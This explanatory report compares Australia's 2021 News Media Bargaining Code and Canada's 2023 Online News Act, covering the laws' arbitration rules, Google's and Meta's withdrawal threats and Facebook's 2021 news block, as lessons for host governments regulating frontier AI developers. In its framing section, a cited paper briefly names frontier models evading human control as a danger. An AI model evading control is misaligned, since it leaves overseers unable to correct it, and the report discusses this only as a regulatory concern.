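# What News Bargaining Laws in Australia and Canada Show About Governing Frontier AI Developers

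## What are news bargaining laws, and why compare them with AI regulation?

A news bargaining law requires a large platform to negotiate payment with news publishers, with a penalty or an imposed price if the talks fail. A platform here is a company such as Google or Meta whose search or social media service carries other people's content. Australia passed the first such law, the News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code ("the Code"), in 2021, and Canada followed with its Online News Act in 2023. Both governments had Google and Facebook's owner in mind, which renamed itself Meta between the two laws. The companies objected to paying, and in Australia each threatened to withdraw a service or feature from the whole country.

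### Where the advertising money went

Newspapers long relied on advertising revenue, much of it from classifieds, the small paid notices for jobs, houses and second-hand cars. In Australia, classified revenue fell from A$2 billion in 2001 to A$200 million in 2016 (A$3.7 billion to A$225 million after adjusting for inflation), according to Dearman and Pyburne in *Bills Digest No. 48, 2020–21*, a briefing for members of the Australian parliament. The classifieds moved to online marketplaces, a different business from search or social media, so the loss can't all be attributed to Google and Facebook.

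Google and Facebook took most of the rest of the advertising that moved online. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition regulator, estimated that of every A$100 advertisers spent online, excluding classifieds, A$47 went to Google, A$24 to Facebook and A$29 to everyone else (Pash, 2019, *Here's who gets the biggest share of each $100 spent*). The two platforms had captured more than 80% of the growth in online advertising over the previous three years.

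Newsrooms shrank over the same period. According to the regulator's figures in *ACCC seeks to restore balance in the media industry*, by the law firm MinterEllison, 106 local and regional titles closed between 2008 and 2018, and the number of journalists at traditional print and online news businesses fell by 26% between 2006 and 2016. Publishers meanwhile came to depend on the companies that were beating them in the advertising market, because readers increasingly reached news stories through search results or Facebook posts.

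### The case for making platforms pay

After an inquiry lasting a year and a half, the ACCC called Google and Facebook "critical and unavoidable partners" for many Australian businesses, including news publishers, in its final report, *Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019). Australia later explained the reasoning in *News Media and Digital Platforms* (2021), a note for a meeting of the OECD's competition committee.

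The reasoning is that publishers and platforms have unequal bargaining power. Google and Facebook benefit from having Australian news as a whole on their services, but each publisher needs either platform more than that platform needs it. A newspaper that leaves Google loses a large part of its audience, while Google still has news from other publishers. A publisher negotiating alone therefore accepts worse terms than it would if the two sides needed each other equally, which leaves it less money for reporting. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC, said that without a law to back the publishers, the platforms would keep offering terms on a "take-it-or-leave-it basis".

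The ACCC acknowledged that many suppliers have a customer or distributor they cannot do without. It wanted the government to intervene in this case because reporting on courts, councils and governments benefits people who never pay for it. Monash Lens' *Consumer watchdog* described this as the first time a government agency had declared journalism an appropriate area for government action even though private businesses produce most of it.

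This argument holds even if the platforms' links to news harmed nobody and made both platforms and publishers richer, because the complaint is about how they divide the gain. Some publishers went further. The chairman of Nine Entertainment, one of Australia's largest media groups, suggested that the technology companies pay about A$600 million a year into a fund for Australian media, and his counterpart at News Corp thought that figure was far too low.

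### The case against

The main objection to news bargaining laws is that platforms send publishers readers for free and so owe them nothing. Colangelo sets out this objection in full in *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, which takes money from companies with interests on both sides of the question. He disputes the charge that platforms free-ride, or profit from journalism that somebody else paid for. A link with a few lines of text may satisfy readers, who then never click through (economists call this the substitution effect). It may also bring in readers who would not otherwise have found the story (the market expansion effect). Only measurement can show which effect is larger, and Colangelo argues that the governments that passed these laws had not measured either.

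Colangelo lists five studies, none of which finds free-riding. Two examine the closure of Google News in Spain in 2014, after a law imposed a compulsory fee for excerpts. People then read less news overall, and small publishers suffered most, whereas newspapers' own sites should have gained if Google News had been keeping readers from them. Another study looked at seven weeks in which Google News carried nothing from the Associated Press, and also found that the aggregator and the news sites helped each other. When Google added a strip of local links to its news page in the United States, visits to local outlets rose. He also cites the precedent of television, which took readers and advertising from newspapers and relied on their reporting, without anyone proposing that broadcasters should compensate them.

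These results seriously weaken the claim that links hurt publishers, but they are too narrow to fully support the objection, because they concern Google, mostly its news page, and none of them tests Facebook. They also support the ACCC on one point. A publisher that loses readers when the links disappear depends on those links, and the regulator's argument began with that dependence. Colangelo replies that if the links are worth so much, perhaps publishers should pay the platforms. The Australian government partly agreed. Before it introduced its bill, it accepted that any assessment of value should count the traffic that platforms send to publishers. But the Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the Code's first year, explains that the drafters took care to prevent any arbitrator from ordering a publisher to pay a platform.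 That rule would have been unnecessary if the Code did nothing more than correct bargaining power.

The disagreement is about whether Google and Meta or taxpayers should fund journalism. The ACCC had proposed grants of about A$50 million a year for local reporting, alongside its codes of conduct. Making the platforms pay appeals to governments because it costs their budgets nothing, but it also makes the result depend on two companies that can refuse.

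### From 2017 to December 2026

- December 2017: the Australian government directs the ACCC to investigate how search engines and social media affect competition in media and advertising.
- July 2019: the ACCC publishes its final report. ACCC's *Holistic dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms*, the accompanying press release, counts 23 recommendations, among them codes to address the bargaining imbalance.
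- April 2020: with little progress on a voluntary code, the government orders a compulsory one.
- February 2021: Facebook blocks news in Australia for eight days, just before parliament passes the Code.
- March 2021: the Code takes effect.
- November 2022: the Australian Treasury counts more than 30 deals between platforms and publishers. The minister has not yet applied the Code's duties to any platform.
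- 2023: Canada passes the Online News Act. Meta removes news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agrees to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption, a release from compulsory bargaining.
- 2024: Meta declines to renew its Australian deals. In December, as the Shepparton News records, the government announces a new scheme, the News Bargaining Incentive.
- March 2025: Google's money starts to reach Canadian news organisations.
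- August 2026: Australia's parliament passes the Incentive, a levy on platforms' local advertising revenue that applies, as Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, put it, whether they carry news or not. In the same month trade talks between Canada and the United States break down.
- November 2026: Meta still blocks news in Canada. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, quotes the company's Canadian policy director, who expects the trade talks to settle the matter.
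- 2 December 2026: a Canadian trade union protests to the culture minister in Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), after reports that the government had been close to exempting Meta before the talks collapsed.

### Why compare this with frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The paper gives three reasons why such models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a widely used model is hard to prevent, and models can spread quickly beyond their developer. It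 calls for safety standards, compulsory reporting to regulators and enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

A government that tries any of this will be in a similar position to Australia's and Canada's. The leading AI developers are few, rich and mostly American, and one of them, Google, was also a target of the news bargaining laws. Nearly every country would therefore be regulating them as a host government, the government of a place where a foreign company sells its service. It would also have to deal with the company's home government, the government of the country where the company is based, which for both Google and Meta is the United States. The host government wants the service to continue because its voters and businesses use it, and the company knows this and can threaten to leave.

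What each side can then extract depends on its leverage, meaning its ability to make the other side worse off for refusing a deal without doing itself more harm than it can bear. Leverage rests on each party's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Google's managing director for Australia described the company's outside option when she said that the draft Code would leave it "no real choice but to stop making Google search available in Australia". Dearman and Pyburne, briefing parliament at the time, treated this as the main practical risk of the bill. They added that rival platforms appeared eager to take Google's place, which gave Australia an outside option too.

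Flew and Wilding, writing about the ACCC's report, named the scope for small nations to manage the power of global platform companies as one of its difficulties. The bargaining laws are among the few cases in which medium-sized countries tried to manage that power, the companies threatened to withdraw, and the outcome was public. An AI developer also supplies its service over the internet and could in principle withdraw it from one country, so a minister drafting an AI law has good reason to ask how the earlier threats turned out.

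### How much two linked cases can prove

However, the evidence is thin, because it covers only two countries and the same two companies. The cases are also not independent. Canada modelled its Act on the Australian Code, as Gabrielle Gallant, a former government press secretary who wants the Act repealed, noted in the magazine Policy Options. By 2023, the Canadian government knew that Australia had got its deals, and Meta knew what such deals cost and how the public had reacted to eight days without news. Meta's actions in Canada were therefore partly a response to what had happened in Australia.

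The companies were also thinking about other countries. Australia's treasurer told parliament that the world would be watching his bill, and the ACCC hoped that action in several countries would push the platforms to deal more fairly in all of them. A company that expects other countries to copy the first law has reason to fight it harder than the money at stake in one market would justify, or to pay quietly on terms that set no precedent. Its conduct therefore shows only partly what Australian news was worth to it. The contracts might have shown more, but the parties kept them confidential, even from the Treasury's reviewers.

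Even two cases can show that a company may carry out a threat to withdraw, so such threats can't be dismissed as empty. Murray (2026), in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*, found that Meta's block was still in place in November, about three years after it began. But two cases are too few to establish how often companies carry out such threats or which feature of a law provokes them.

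AI regulation also differs from the news laws in ways that could make the analogy fail. The bargaining laws demanded money, which a government can count, whereas safety rules require a company to test, disclose, delay or withhold something, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether it has complied. News was a side product for the platforms, so Facebook could drop it and keep selling advertising on everything else. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, the model is the main product, and leaving a country means giving up the customers there. Publishers stood to gain directly from the bargaining laws and could argue for them in their own newspapers, while the people whom a safety rule protects are scattered and mostly unaware of it. A dangerous model can do harm in a country where its developer sells nothing, so a withdrawal may not remove the problem the law was meant to solve. The United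 States also has a security interest in what frontier models can do, which it never had in news links.

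## How do the Australian and Canadian laws make platforms bargain?

Both laws let publishers require a platform to negotiate, but neither sets a price for news. If the talks fail, the dispute goes to final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one offer and the arbitrators must choose one. Both governments wanted arbitration to be a last resort, because the prospect of it would give companies good reason to sign deals beforehand. The laws differ in how a company becomes subject to this procedure and what it must do to get out.

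### Australia: a duty that waits for the minister

The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) contains the Code. To use it, a publisher applies to the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which must register any business that passes four tests. The business must earn more than A$150,000 a year. Its titles must exist mainly to produce core news, meaning reports on matters of public significance or on issues that inform democratic decisions. They must operate mostly in Australia for Australian audiences. They must also follow recognised journalistic standards, or comparable standards of their own, and be editorially independent of the subjects they cover. ACMA had registered 34 businesses by October 2022, according to the Australian Treasury.

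Registration gives a publisher rights only against a designated platform. To designate a platform, the minister formally decides that the Code's duties apply to a named company and to particular services it runs. The minister must first consider whether there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power between the company and Australian news businesses, and whether the company has already made a significant contribution to the Australian news industry through deals with publishers. Parliament added the second requirement in February 2021, during the dispute with Facebook. The company then gets written notice at least 30 days before the decision can take effect.

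Under the condition about existing deals, a company can avoid designation by signing enough deals first. The Act doesn't say how many deals are enough or what they must be worth, so the minister can still threaten to designate a company that has signed some deals and refused others. The minister had designated no company by the time of the Treasury's review, so the 34 registered publishers had rights they could not enforce against any company. Google and Meta were trying to avoid the duties described below.

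A designated company must explain to each registered publisher what kinds of data it supplies about how people use news on its service, although it need not hand over the data. It must also give 14 days' notice of certain changes to its algorithms, the programs that decide what users see. The rule covers changes that are mainly intended to alter how the service distributes content and are likely to significantly affect traffic to registered publishers as a whole. A change that moved readers from one newspaper to another would therefore not require notice, even if one of them lost many readers. Routine maintenance is exempt, and in an urgent matter of public interest the company may give notice up to 48 hours after the change.

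The company may not discriminate among publishers because they have registered, asked to bargain or won payment, so it cannot punish a publisher by ranking its stories lower. The ban covers every digital service the company runs, including those the minister has not designated. The company may still pay publishers different amounts, and it may agree to rank a particular type of content from a publisher higher.

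Bargaining begins when a registered publisher notifies the platform of the issues it wants to discuss. Several publishers may appoint one representative, and the Act exempts them from the competition law that would otherwise restrict joint negotiation by rivals. Both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they have not agreed after three months, ACMA appoints a mediator. Mediation lasts two months, or four if both sides want longer. After that, only the publisher may call for arbitration, which is limited to payment.

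The parties choose a panel, normally of three, and split its costs equally. If they cannot agree on the members, ACMA appoints them. Each side may make one request for information, which matters because the platform knows far more than the publisher about how people use news on its service. Each then submits a lump sum covering two years of news and cannot change it afterwards. The panel must weigh:

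- what the news is worth to the platform, and what being on the platform is worth to the publisher;
- what it costs the publisher to produce the news and the platform to carry it;
- whether the payment would place an undue burden on the platform's commercial interests;
- the imbalance of bargaining power.

The panel must then accept one of the two offers, unless both are highly likely to do serious harm to Australian news coverage or consumers, in which case it adjusts the more reasonable one. A platform gains nothing by refusing to make an offer, because the panel would then work from the publisher's offer alone.

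In Australia, a company that negotiates in bad faith, discriminates among publishers or ignores an arbitration award faces the top tier of competition law penalties, which in 2021 could reach 10% of annual turnover. The maximum penalty for failing to give notice of an algorithm change was much lower, at 6,000 penalty units, or about A$1.3 million at the time.

A designated company can still avoid most of these obligations by contract. It may make a standard offer to all registered publishers or agree terms with one of them, and the contract can provide that the bargaining and arbitration rules do not apply between the two parties. The company could also stop carrying news, which would leave it nothing to bargain over, because the bargaining rules concern the news that a service makes available. The ban on discrimination does not prevent this, because a company that removed every news publisher,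 Australian and foreign, would treat them all alike.

### Canada: a duty that applies automatically

The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) applies to any platform that carries news and has a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses, judged by its size and market position. The government does not have to designate the platform first. Under the Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024), a company is covered if its worldwide revenue exceeds C$1 billion a year and it runs a search engine or social media service with at least 20 million monthly users in Canada, about half the population. The company must determine for itself whether it meets these thresholds and, if so, notify the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, within 180 days.

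The CRTC has a larger role than ACMA. It decides which news businesses are eligible, writes a code of conduct for the bargaining, hears complaints of discrimination, grants exemptions and imposes fines. It also makes sure that both sides take part in good faith, but it does not set the price, and independent arbitrators choose between the two sides' offers (CRTC, 2024). Most news businesses qualify if they regularly employ at least two journalists in Canada, cover general news rather than a single subject such as sport, and follow a code of ethics. There are separate routes for Indigenous outlets, community and campus stations, and organisations that tax law already recognises as journalistic.

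In Canada, an eligible publisher or group of publishers starts the process, and the platform must take part. Negotiation lasts 90 days, followed by 120 days of mediation. Either side may then ask for arbitration, which takes another 45 days and is heard by a panel of three arbitrators from a list the CRTC keeps. The panel may divide its costs according to each side's ability to pay, which is easier on a small publisher than Australia's equal split.

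Canadian arbitrators also have more power to reject an offer than Australian ones, who can depart from the two offers only if both would do serious harm. A Canadian panel must dismiss any offer that it considers inconsistent with fairness in the news market or with the market's sustainability. If it dismisses one side's offer, the other side's wins, and if it dismisses both, the parties submit new ones. In a committee hearing (openparliament.ca), a member of parliament quoted the law professor Michael Geist, who asked why a system that already encourages reasonable offers would need such a rule. He concluded that it was useful only against a platform that made a low offer because it had examined the evidence and found no sign that it owed anything. The Internet Society Canada Chapter (2023) objected that the rule lets arbitrators decide questions of public interest that a regulator should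 decide. Both criticisms have merit, because a panel can reject a platform's offer as unfair and leave the publisher's as the winner.

Under Canada's Act, the CRTC can fine a company up to C$10 million for its first violation and C$15 million for each later one, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A company that refused to bargain for 30 days could in principle owe C$445 million, but the CRTC must consider its ability to pay and may impose fines only to secure compliance, not to punish.

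### The Canadian exemption

An exemption from compulsory bargaining lasts up to five years and is renewable. The CRTC must grant one if the company's deals with publishers, taken together, satisfy eight criteria. The deals must:

1. pay news businesses fairly;
2. ensure that an appropriate share of the money supports news production;
3. protect editorial independence;
4. contribute to the sustainability of the Canadian news market;
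5. benefit a significant portion of independent local news businesses;
6. involve a range of commercial and non-profit outlets across every province and territory, both language communities, and Black and other racialised communities;
7. benefit a significant portion of Indigenous outlets;
8. benefit a significant portion of outlets that serve English speakers in Quebec or French speakers elsewhere.

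These criteria leave much to the CRTC's judgement, so the government's regulations set out a simpler route. For at least 60 days, the company publishes an open call to every eligible news business that wants money. It can then sign a single agreement with one group that all of them may join. If the agreement provides enough money, and the group shares it according to how many staff each member employs to produce original online news, the CRTC must treat five of the eight criteria as met. The public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, may receive no more than 7% of the money, and other broadcasters no more than 30%.

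The regulations also fix the amount for the search engine with the most advertising revenue, which is Google's. The amount is the C$100 million a year that Google agreed to pay, rising with inflation. Any other platform has to persuade the CRTC that its payments are sufficient given its share of Canadian internet advertising, and it cannot know in advance what sum would be enough.

The government changed several rules after hearing from Google and openly explained why in the Canada Gazette. An earlier draft gave companies 30 days to notify the CRTC. Google feared that it would face arbitration before it could sign the deals needed for an exemption, so the government extended the period to 180 days. Google also complained that the draft formula for its contribution set a minimum but no maximum, and some publishers shared the worry because they did not want to lose Google's traffic. The government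 replaced the formula with the fixed amount "to ensure Google's continued participation". It also answered Google's objection to a "link tax" by stating that deals need not include payment for only giving access to news. The Act, however, treats an index of news as a way of making news available. No minister decides which companies the Canadian Act covers, but the government still bargained with Google over the terms of its exemption.

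The Act applies only to platforms that make news available in Canada, so a company can also avoid it by removing news, as Meta did. Parliament had left this option open as of mid-June 2026, when the government's consolidated text of the Act contained no amendment later than December 2023.

### How final-offer arbitration works

Suppose a publisher asks for $30 million, the platform offers $10 million, and the arbitrators think $18 million would be fair. The platform's offer is $8 million from the arbitrators' figure and the publisher's demand is $12 million from it, so the publisher gets $10 million. If the publisher had asked for $24 million, its demand would have been only $6 million away, and it would have received the full $24 million. Against an offer of $10 million, any demand between $18 million and $26 million would have won.

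In conventional arbitration, the arbitrators may award any sum they like. If they tend to split the difference, each side can gain by exaggerating. When a publisher demands $30 million and a platform offers $10 million, the award is $20 million, but if the publisher raises its demand to $50 million, the award rises to $30 million. Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrators must choose one side's offer, penalises exaggeration because an extreme demand makes the other side's offer look more reasonable. Kong, Silveira and Tang note in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* that Rod Sims of the ACCC defended Australia's choice on the ground that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated opening demands.

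In practice neither side knows the arbitrators' figure, and this weakens the pressure to be moderate. Suppose both sides believe the figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 million and $28 million, and each cares only about the average result. If the platform offers $8 million, the publisher's possible demands lead to the following results.

| Publisher asks for | Chance of winning | Average payment |
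|---|---|---|
| $24 million | 60% | $17.6 million |
| $28 million | 50% | $18 million |
| $32 million | 40% | $17.6 million |

The publisher does best by asking for $28 million, and by the same reasoning the platform does best by staying at $8 million. If both sides expected a figure between $16 million and $20 million, the platform would do best by offering $16 million and the publisher by asking for $20 million. So the offers are close only when both sides can predict the arbitrators fairly well.

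### What happened in real arbitrations

Kong and colleagues studied pay disputes involving police officers and firefighters in New Jersey, where final-offer arbitration was the default until conventional arbitration replaced it in 1996. They used 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 to estimate how each side chose its offers, then simulated how later disputes would have gone under the old rule. Offers were more moderate under final-offer arbitration, with an average gap between union and employer less than half as wide as under conventional arbitration. Final offers also gave arbitrators information about the right pay rise that was more than twice as precise.

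However, the awards were worse under final-offer arbitration. Kong and colleagues measured how far each award was from the pay rise that would best have served the public, the standard in New Jersey law. The average squared distance was 0.21 under final-offer arbitration and 0.06 under conventional arbitration. Arbitrators learned more from final offers but could not use what they learned to choose a figure between them. The ideal pay rise is an estimate from the model, so this result depends on more assumptions than the finding about the gap between offers.

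The unions were also more averse to risk than the employers. They made more moderate offers and won 63% of the cases, but arbitration was still a worse prospect for them than for a side indifferent to risk, because they disliked the gamble itself. A more risk-averse side negotiates from a weaker position, since it will accept less to avoid arbitration. In a dispute over news, it is not obvious which side would be more averse to risk. A small publisher might badly need the money, while a platform could easily afford to lose one case but might worry about later claims from other publishers and other countries.

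### Was the arbitration arbitrary?

New Jersey's arbitrators could look at recent pay awards in nearby towns, and Kong and colleagues found that these awards helped predict the arbitrators' decisions. An Australian panel would have had no similar history of prices for news links. This made arbitration a gamble for Google, according to *Why "final offer arbitration" is Russian Roulette for Google*, a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo. Search engines had never paid publishers for links, so one arbitrator might think the right price was zero and another ten cents a story. The blog argues that Google made its deals because it could not take that risk. If so, the sums it agreed to pay are poor evidence of what the news was worth to it.

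The objection is right that the outcome of arbitration would have been hard to predict, because the Code lists what the panel must consider but has no formula for turning those considerations into a sum. Publishers faced uncertainty too, and the Australian Treasury accepted that arbitration might leave some of them with little or nothing. But platforms faced more of the risk, because a publisher could not end up owing money, only a publisher could start a case, and a designated platform might face a separate claim from each registered publisher. This made private deals more attractive to the platforms, as the government wanted. No platform was designated, so no case went to arbitration and nobody knows what a panel would have awarded.

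### Who can see the deals, and how the laws compare

Australia's reliance on private deals left the government poorly informed. A designated company and a publisher that contract out of the Code must notify the ACCC but need not disclose the terms. Yet the minister is supposed to judge whether a company's deals contribute significantly to the news industry. The Treasury, whose reviewers had not seen the contracts, recommended that the government consider whether the ACCC could use its information-gathering powers to obtain them.

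In Canada, the CRTC must assess a company's deals before granting an exemption, and it must publish its reasons. A group of publishers that reaches a deal through the compulsory process must file a copy within 15 days. Companies may mark commercial terms as confidential, but the CRTC can disclose information it receives if it finds that disclosure is relevant to a matter before it and in the public interest. Google's total payment is public because the regulations specify the amount.

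| | Australia's Code (2021) | Canada's Online News Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies and services that the minister designates | Search engines and social media services that carry news, have at least 20 million monthly users in Canada and belong to a company with revenue above C$1 billion |
| What triggers the duty to bargain | Designation, followed by notice from a registered publisher | Meeting the thresholds, followed by a request from an eligible publisher or group |
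| Who can start arbitration | The publisher only | Either side |
| How a company gets out | Signing enough deals to avoid designation, contracting out afterwards, or dropping news | Obtaining an exemption, or dropping news |
| What getting out by deals costs | No fixed sum; the minister judges whether the deals are enough | C$100 million a year, indexed, for Google; the CRTC judges what is enough for others |
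| Who sees the deals | The parties; after designation, the ACCC learns that a contract exists | The CRTC, which publishes its decisions but may keep commercial terms confidential |

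## What did Google and Meta do when the laws came, and what did they win?

Google and Facebook threatened to withdraw from Australia, in whole or in part, before the government had introduced a bill. Google told the ACCC and the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, in July 2020 that it would have to cut Australia off if the draft Code became law as written, according to The New Daily (2021). It kept this warning private for six months. Facebook announced its threat in August 2020, when its local managing director wrote in *An Update About Changes to Facebook's Services in Australia* that it would stop people and publishers in Australia from sharing any local or international news on Facebook and Instagram (Easton, 2020). The government still introduced the bill in December.

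### Google threatens to withdraw Search, then signs deals

Google made its threat public at a Senate hearing on 22 January 2021. Its main objection, in Silva (2021), *Mel Silva's opening statement to the Senate Economics Committee Inquiry*, was to paying for links and snippets, the short extracts that appear under a search result. The company asked for three changes:

- The Code should apply to News Showcase, a Google product that pays publishers to select and present stories, instead of to links in Search.
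- Ordinary commercial arbitration, based on comparable deals, should replace final-offer arbitration.
- Google should have to give notice of an algorithm change only if the change was significant and publishers could act on it.

Prime Minister Scott Morrison answered that "we don't respond to threats". The Senate committee recommended no changes to the bill, and the government welcomed its report on 12 February, according to the Australian Treasury.

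Four days later the government announced changes anyway. The Australian Treasury's *Amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) called them technical. Platforms would have a lighter duty to give notice of algorithm changes, which iTnews' *Google, Facebook win media code concessions over algorithmic changes* reported as a concession to both companies. Arbitrators would have to weigh the platform's reasonable costs as well as the publisher's, and could award only a lump sum. In arbitration, the ACCC could only supply facts. The rules against evading the Code would apply from the day it took effect. The House of Representatives made 19 government amendments and passed the bill on 17 February, according to the Parliament of Australia.

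That same week, Google reached a deal with Seven West Media, a large broadcaster and newspaper owner, on 15 February and a three-year global deal with News Corp on 17 February. It was reportedly close to a deal with Nine. According to RMIT, Seven and Nine were each to get about A$30 million a year, but the terms were confidential and the figures came from press reports.

These deals paid for News Showcase, an arrangement the bill made attractive. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) explains that a company could pay a publisher for a service outside the Code, and the publisher could agree in return not to use the Code against a service inside it. Google could therefore pay for Showcase and protect Search from claims. James Meese, a media law researcher quoted in *Google's deals with news publishers* (Elegant, 2021), thought Google was paying above market value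 for that protection. He also expected a tacit agreement, because the government did not want Search to leave.

Google therefore got its first demand through contracts, although parliament had not granted it. It also got part of its third demand. Final-offer arbitration stayed in the law, but Google would face it only if the minister designated the company.

### Facebook blocks news

Facebook carried out its threat on the morning of 18 February, Australian time, the day after the House vote. Under the terms set out in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia* (Easton, 2021), Australian publishers could no longer post, people in Australia could not see or share news from any country, and people elsewhere could not see Australian news. Easton argued that Facebook's position differed from Google's because publishers chose to post on Facebook, whereas a search engine included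 their work without being asked. He said that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds, and that Facebook had sent Australian publishers about 5.1 billion clicks the year before, which the company valued at A$407 million.

The block also removed pages that had nothing to do with news. DW's *Facebook blocks Australian news sites* (2021) reported that the Western Australian fire department's page went blank as the state prepared for "catastrophic fire danger". The block also removed the pages of the national weather bureau, Facebook itself and, during the pandemic, at least three state health departments. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook condemned for shock shutdown as it begins collateral damage clean-up* (2021) reported that several health and fire pages were back by about noon, but those of charities, community groups and some governments were still blank.

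Frydenberg and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were already talking. On 23 February the company announced that it was satisfied with changes the government had agreed to make, and that news would return in the coming days. The Law Society of Ireland's *News Corp agrees Facebook deal for Australia* (2021) gives the length of the block as five days, but this covers only the time until the agreement. The full interruption lasted eight days. Seven West Media announced a deal with Facebook on the day of the agreement, and News Corp announced a three-year contract in March.

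### Did Facebook block the other pages deliberately?

In May 2022, former employees alleged that Facebook had deliberately blocked too much to pressure the government. They had filed documents with the American and Australian authorities, and the Wall Street Journal published their contents. According to the BBC's *Facebook accused of deliberately disrupting Australia emergency services*, the documents reportedly show that Facebook kept a database of news organisations but wrote a cruder rule for the block instead of using it. The rule counted a source as news if at least 60% of its shared content was news. When employees raised concerns, a product manager replied that the policy and legal team's guidance was "to be over-inclusive and refine as we get more information".

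*How Meta Extorted Australia* (2022), a briefing by Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab and Reset Australia, two groups critical of the company, adds that Facebook had formed a team in August 2020 to respond to the Code. It says the team skipped the usual trial run and offered no appeals process. After the agreement, Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, wrote to the team, "We landed exactly where we wanted to".

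Meta denied the allegation and said that a technical error had kept it from exempting government pages as intended. The documents partly support this. Facebook tried to exclude government and education pages, but some of its lists didn't work and others were incomplete. UNSW's *Stuff-up or conspiracy?* (2022), by the regulation scholar Rob Nicholls, points out that the company exempted web addresses ending in ".gov", which American agencies use, but not the Australian ".gov.au". That looks more like carelessness than a plan to block the pages of Australian fire services.

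In *The Real Story of What Happened With News on Facebook in Australia*, Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, argued that Facebook had to act before the law came into force and so "erred on the side of over-enforcement". There may have been a legal reason to act before the rules against evasion took effect. But haste is a weaker excuse, because Clegg also wrote that Facebook had warned of this step six months earlier, which left enough time to test a list of hospitals and fire services. The published documents show that Facebook knowingly chose a method that would also block pages that were not news, but they do not show that it set out to block emergency services. Executives would have welcomed the outcome of the talks whether or not the wider block was deliberate.

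Facebook apologised and its reputation suffered, but it faced few legal consequences. Allan Fels, a former ACCC chair, had suggested that the people harmed might bring class actions, but more than a year later Nicholls had seen none.

### What the February amendments changed

In the Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021), the government announced the changes it had agreed with Facebook. The Senate adopted them on 24 February, and the House accepted them the next day.

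| Subject | Bill after the House vote of 17 February | Act as finally passed |
|---|---|---|
| What the minister must consider before designating a platform | Whether there is a significant imbalance of bargaining power | The imbalance, and whether the company's deals have contributed significantly to the Australian news industry |
| Warning to the company | None required | Written notice at least 30 days before the decision |
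| Ban on discrimination among publishers | No stated exception for commercial deals | Exceptions for different payments, and for an agreed higher ranking of a type of content |
| If three months of talks fail | The publisher may start arbitration | Mediation comes first, for up to two months, or four if both sides agree |

The first amendment helped the companies most because it let them avoid designation by signing deals, and the notice period gave them a month to sign more. Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab and Reset Australia feared that a company could also use that month to repeat the tactics of February 2021.

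The third amendment removed a legal risk from private deals, since a publisher could no longer claim discrimination just because a platform paid a rival more. Mediation lengthened the wait for arbitration from three months to as many as five, or seven if the publisher agreed, and that delay hurts a small newspaper more than it hurts Google or Facebook.

The government also promised to confirm in the bill's explanatory memorandum that the Code would apply only to the extent that a platform made news available. Brown took this to mean that Facebook could still remove news and so avoid a forced negotiation. She said in a statement, reported by Nieman Lab (2021), that the company would "support the publishers we choose to".

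Whether the block produced these amendments is in dispute. Nicholls thought it unclear, since the government might have made the main change in the Senate anyway. Kevin Chan, Facebook's head of policy in Canada, later told Canadian members of parliament that the block was a response to an unworkable law, not a negotiation (transcript at openparliament.ca). That is hard to reconcile with what the company said on 23 February, when it attributed its decision to restore news to the government's "changes and guarantees". Less than two weeks before that, the government had also welcomed a recommendation to leave the bill unchanged. The block very probably affected at least the timing and wording of the amendments.

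Accounts differ on how much the amendments weakened the law. The critics' briefing argues that they made it highly unlikely that the minister would designate any large platform, but the minister can still designate a company whose deals are inadequate. On 16 February, before the block began, the government had already described private bargaining as a central feature of the Code, so the main amendment wrote an existing government preference into law. Rod Sims, who had overseen the Code's design at the ACCC, dismissed that amendment as tidying up a definition. He had an interest in defending the law, and the critics had an interest in making Facebook's gains look large.

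### Deals, but no designation

Google and Meta kept signing deals with publishers after the Code took effect. By the time of its 2022 review, the Australian Treasury understood that Google had reached 23 agreements, and Meta reported 13. But Meta appeared to stop negotiating in the second half of 2021, saying that its budget was limited and that some publishers would inevitably go without. Google signed with the public multicultural broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a non-profit site where academics write for the public, but Meta refused both. SBS had begun preliminary talks with Meta in February 2021. In July, Meta told SBS that it would not negotiate, and SBS said it never received a reason.

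A minister might have been expected to use the power to designate in this situation. Sims argued in May 2022 that designating Facebook would be appropriate unless it did more deals, since SBS and The Conversation would qualify under any sensible criteria. The Australian Treasury's *News Media Bargaining Code Review*, a set of internal briefings, shows that in August 2023 no platform had yet been designated and neither publisher had a deal with Meta. Later, in *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism*, Sims was still urging the government to activate the Code against Google.

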